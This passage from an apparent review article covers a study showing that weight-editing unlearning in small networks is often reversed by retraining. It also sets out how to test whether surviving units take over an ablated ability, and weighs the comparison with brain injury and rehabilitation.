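Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied networks small enough to show directly where each piece of knowledge was stored. They trained two-layer networks to recognise several combinations of inputs, such as four particular inputs all being on. They then made the networks stop recognising one combination. Two of their methods edited the existing weights but left the pattern for that combination almost intact. Further training often restored recognition, even when the training used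 only the other combinations.

To see how the ability returned, the researchers compared the change in the weights during removal, *d*, with the change during retraining, *r*. They split *r* into a part along the same line as *d* and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel fraction, which is the length of the part along the line divided by the length of *r*, averaged between 0.91 and 1.00 in every condition. A random change to four weights would give about 0.42. Recovery had mostly reversed the original edit, with little sign of a new solution.

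Retraining most plausibly reversed the edit, because the ability returned. The parallel fraction alone does not prove this. It ignores the sign of the change, so a further move in the direction of the edit would score just as highly. The weights for one combination may also tend to rise and fall together regardless of the training.

Kodama and colleagues got a different result with the third method, which trained a new network to imitate the original on everything except the unwanted combination. The new network's weights for that combination did not resemble the old ones. Training on the other combinations never restored recognition, and training on the missing one took a median of 17 epochs, compared with 7 and 10 after the two editing methods. Relearning time can therefore help distinguish a suppressed ability from one that is gone.

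### A fair test of takeover

To show that surviving units have taken over an ability, researchers would first have to train the network until it stops improving, so that later gains cannot come from unfinished learning. As a further check, they should give an intact copy the same extra training as the damaged one. They would also have to reset the removed units to zero after every step of retraining, so that those units cannot regrow.

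They could then compare the time to relearn the ability with the time to learn it from scratch. Both networks should lack the same units and have to reach the same score. If *T*r is the number of training steps for the damaged network and *T*s the number for the network that starts from scratch, the saving is

saving = 1 − *T*r / *T*s.

If the damaged network needs 200 steps and the new one 1,000, the saving is 0.8, so the surviving weights must have contained much that was useful for the ability. A saving near zero would mean that the damaged network had in effect learned the ability afresh. For a language model, training "from scratch" should start from a model that has general knowledge of language but has not yet learned the particular task. Otherwise the comparison would also include the time needed to learn the language.

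Researchers should also remove randomly chosen units from other copies of the network, taking the same number from the same layers. If performance drops as much and recovers as quickly in these copies, the targeted units were not special. If it drops much less, the researchers could remove more random units until the initial drops match, then compare recovery times again.

The researchers cannot tell from relearning time which units now support the ability. To find out, they would have to ablate the units that have become more important, using the same two controls as in a second-lesion test on animals. If the ability fails only when the recovered network loses those units, they have taken over. The recovery would still not show that the original units were unnecessary before the first ablation.

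Lo and colleagues tested random ablation in one model but did not make the other comparisons. Gong and colleagues did ablate the substitutes, but without retraining, so their results concern backups that were already available before the ablation.

### How far the comparison with brains goes

The comparison is most useful for memory and other abilities that depend on many shared connections. The mathematics of distributed storage does not depend on the units being artificial, so if the brain stores the meanings of words in a similar way, practice with some words should also restore others. EE's improvement fits this prediction. Plaut's network may also help explain why equally impaired patients might respond differently to the same therapy.

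But a network's training is a poor model of how a patient relearns. The algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to the error and changes it accordingly. Physiologists know of no signal in the brain that specifies the change needed at every synapse so precisely. A monkey that drops a pellet can feel and see that it failed, but this feedback does not specify how each neuron in its premotor cortex should change. Lo and colleagues' models also received the correct label for every word in about 15,000 sentences per epoch, far more feedback than patients get in therapy. How quickly a network recovers is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a brain could.

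An ordinary network also does not recover by itself. Backup heads may limit the initial loss, but after that the network's score stays the same until someone changes its weights. A brain can recover without practice, as the zebra finches that lost Nif did. Some models try to include spontaneous recovery. *Rehabilitation of brain damage* proposes that circuits with a small loss of connections tend to recover unaided, those with a major loss do not, and a group in between needs carefully targeted therapy. The paper implements this account in a neural network.

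Brain damage also differs from damage to an artificial network. Dead neurons in the adult cortex do not grow back, but a researcher can restore a zeroed unit exactly from a saved copy, and retraining can sometimes restore it unintentionally. In most networks, the surviving units also keep their connections to the next layer, whereas a stroke in the internal capsule can disconnect healthy cortex from the hand.
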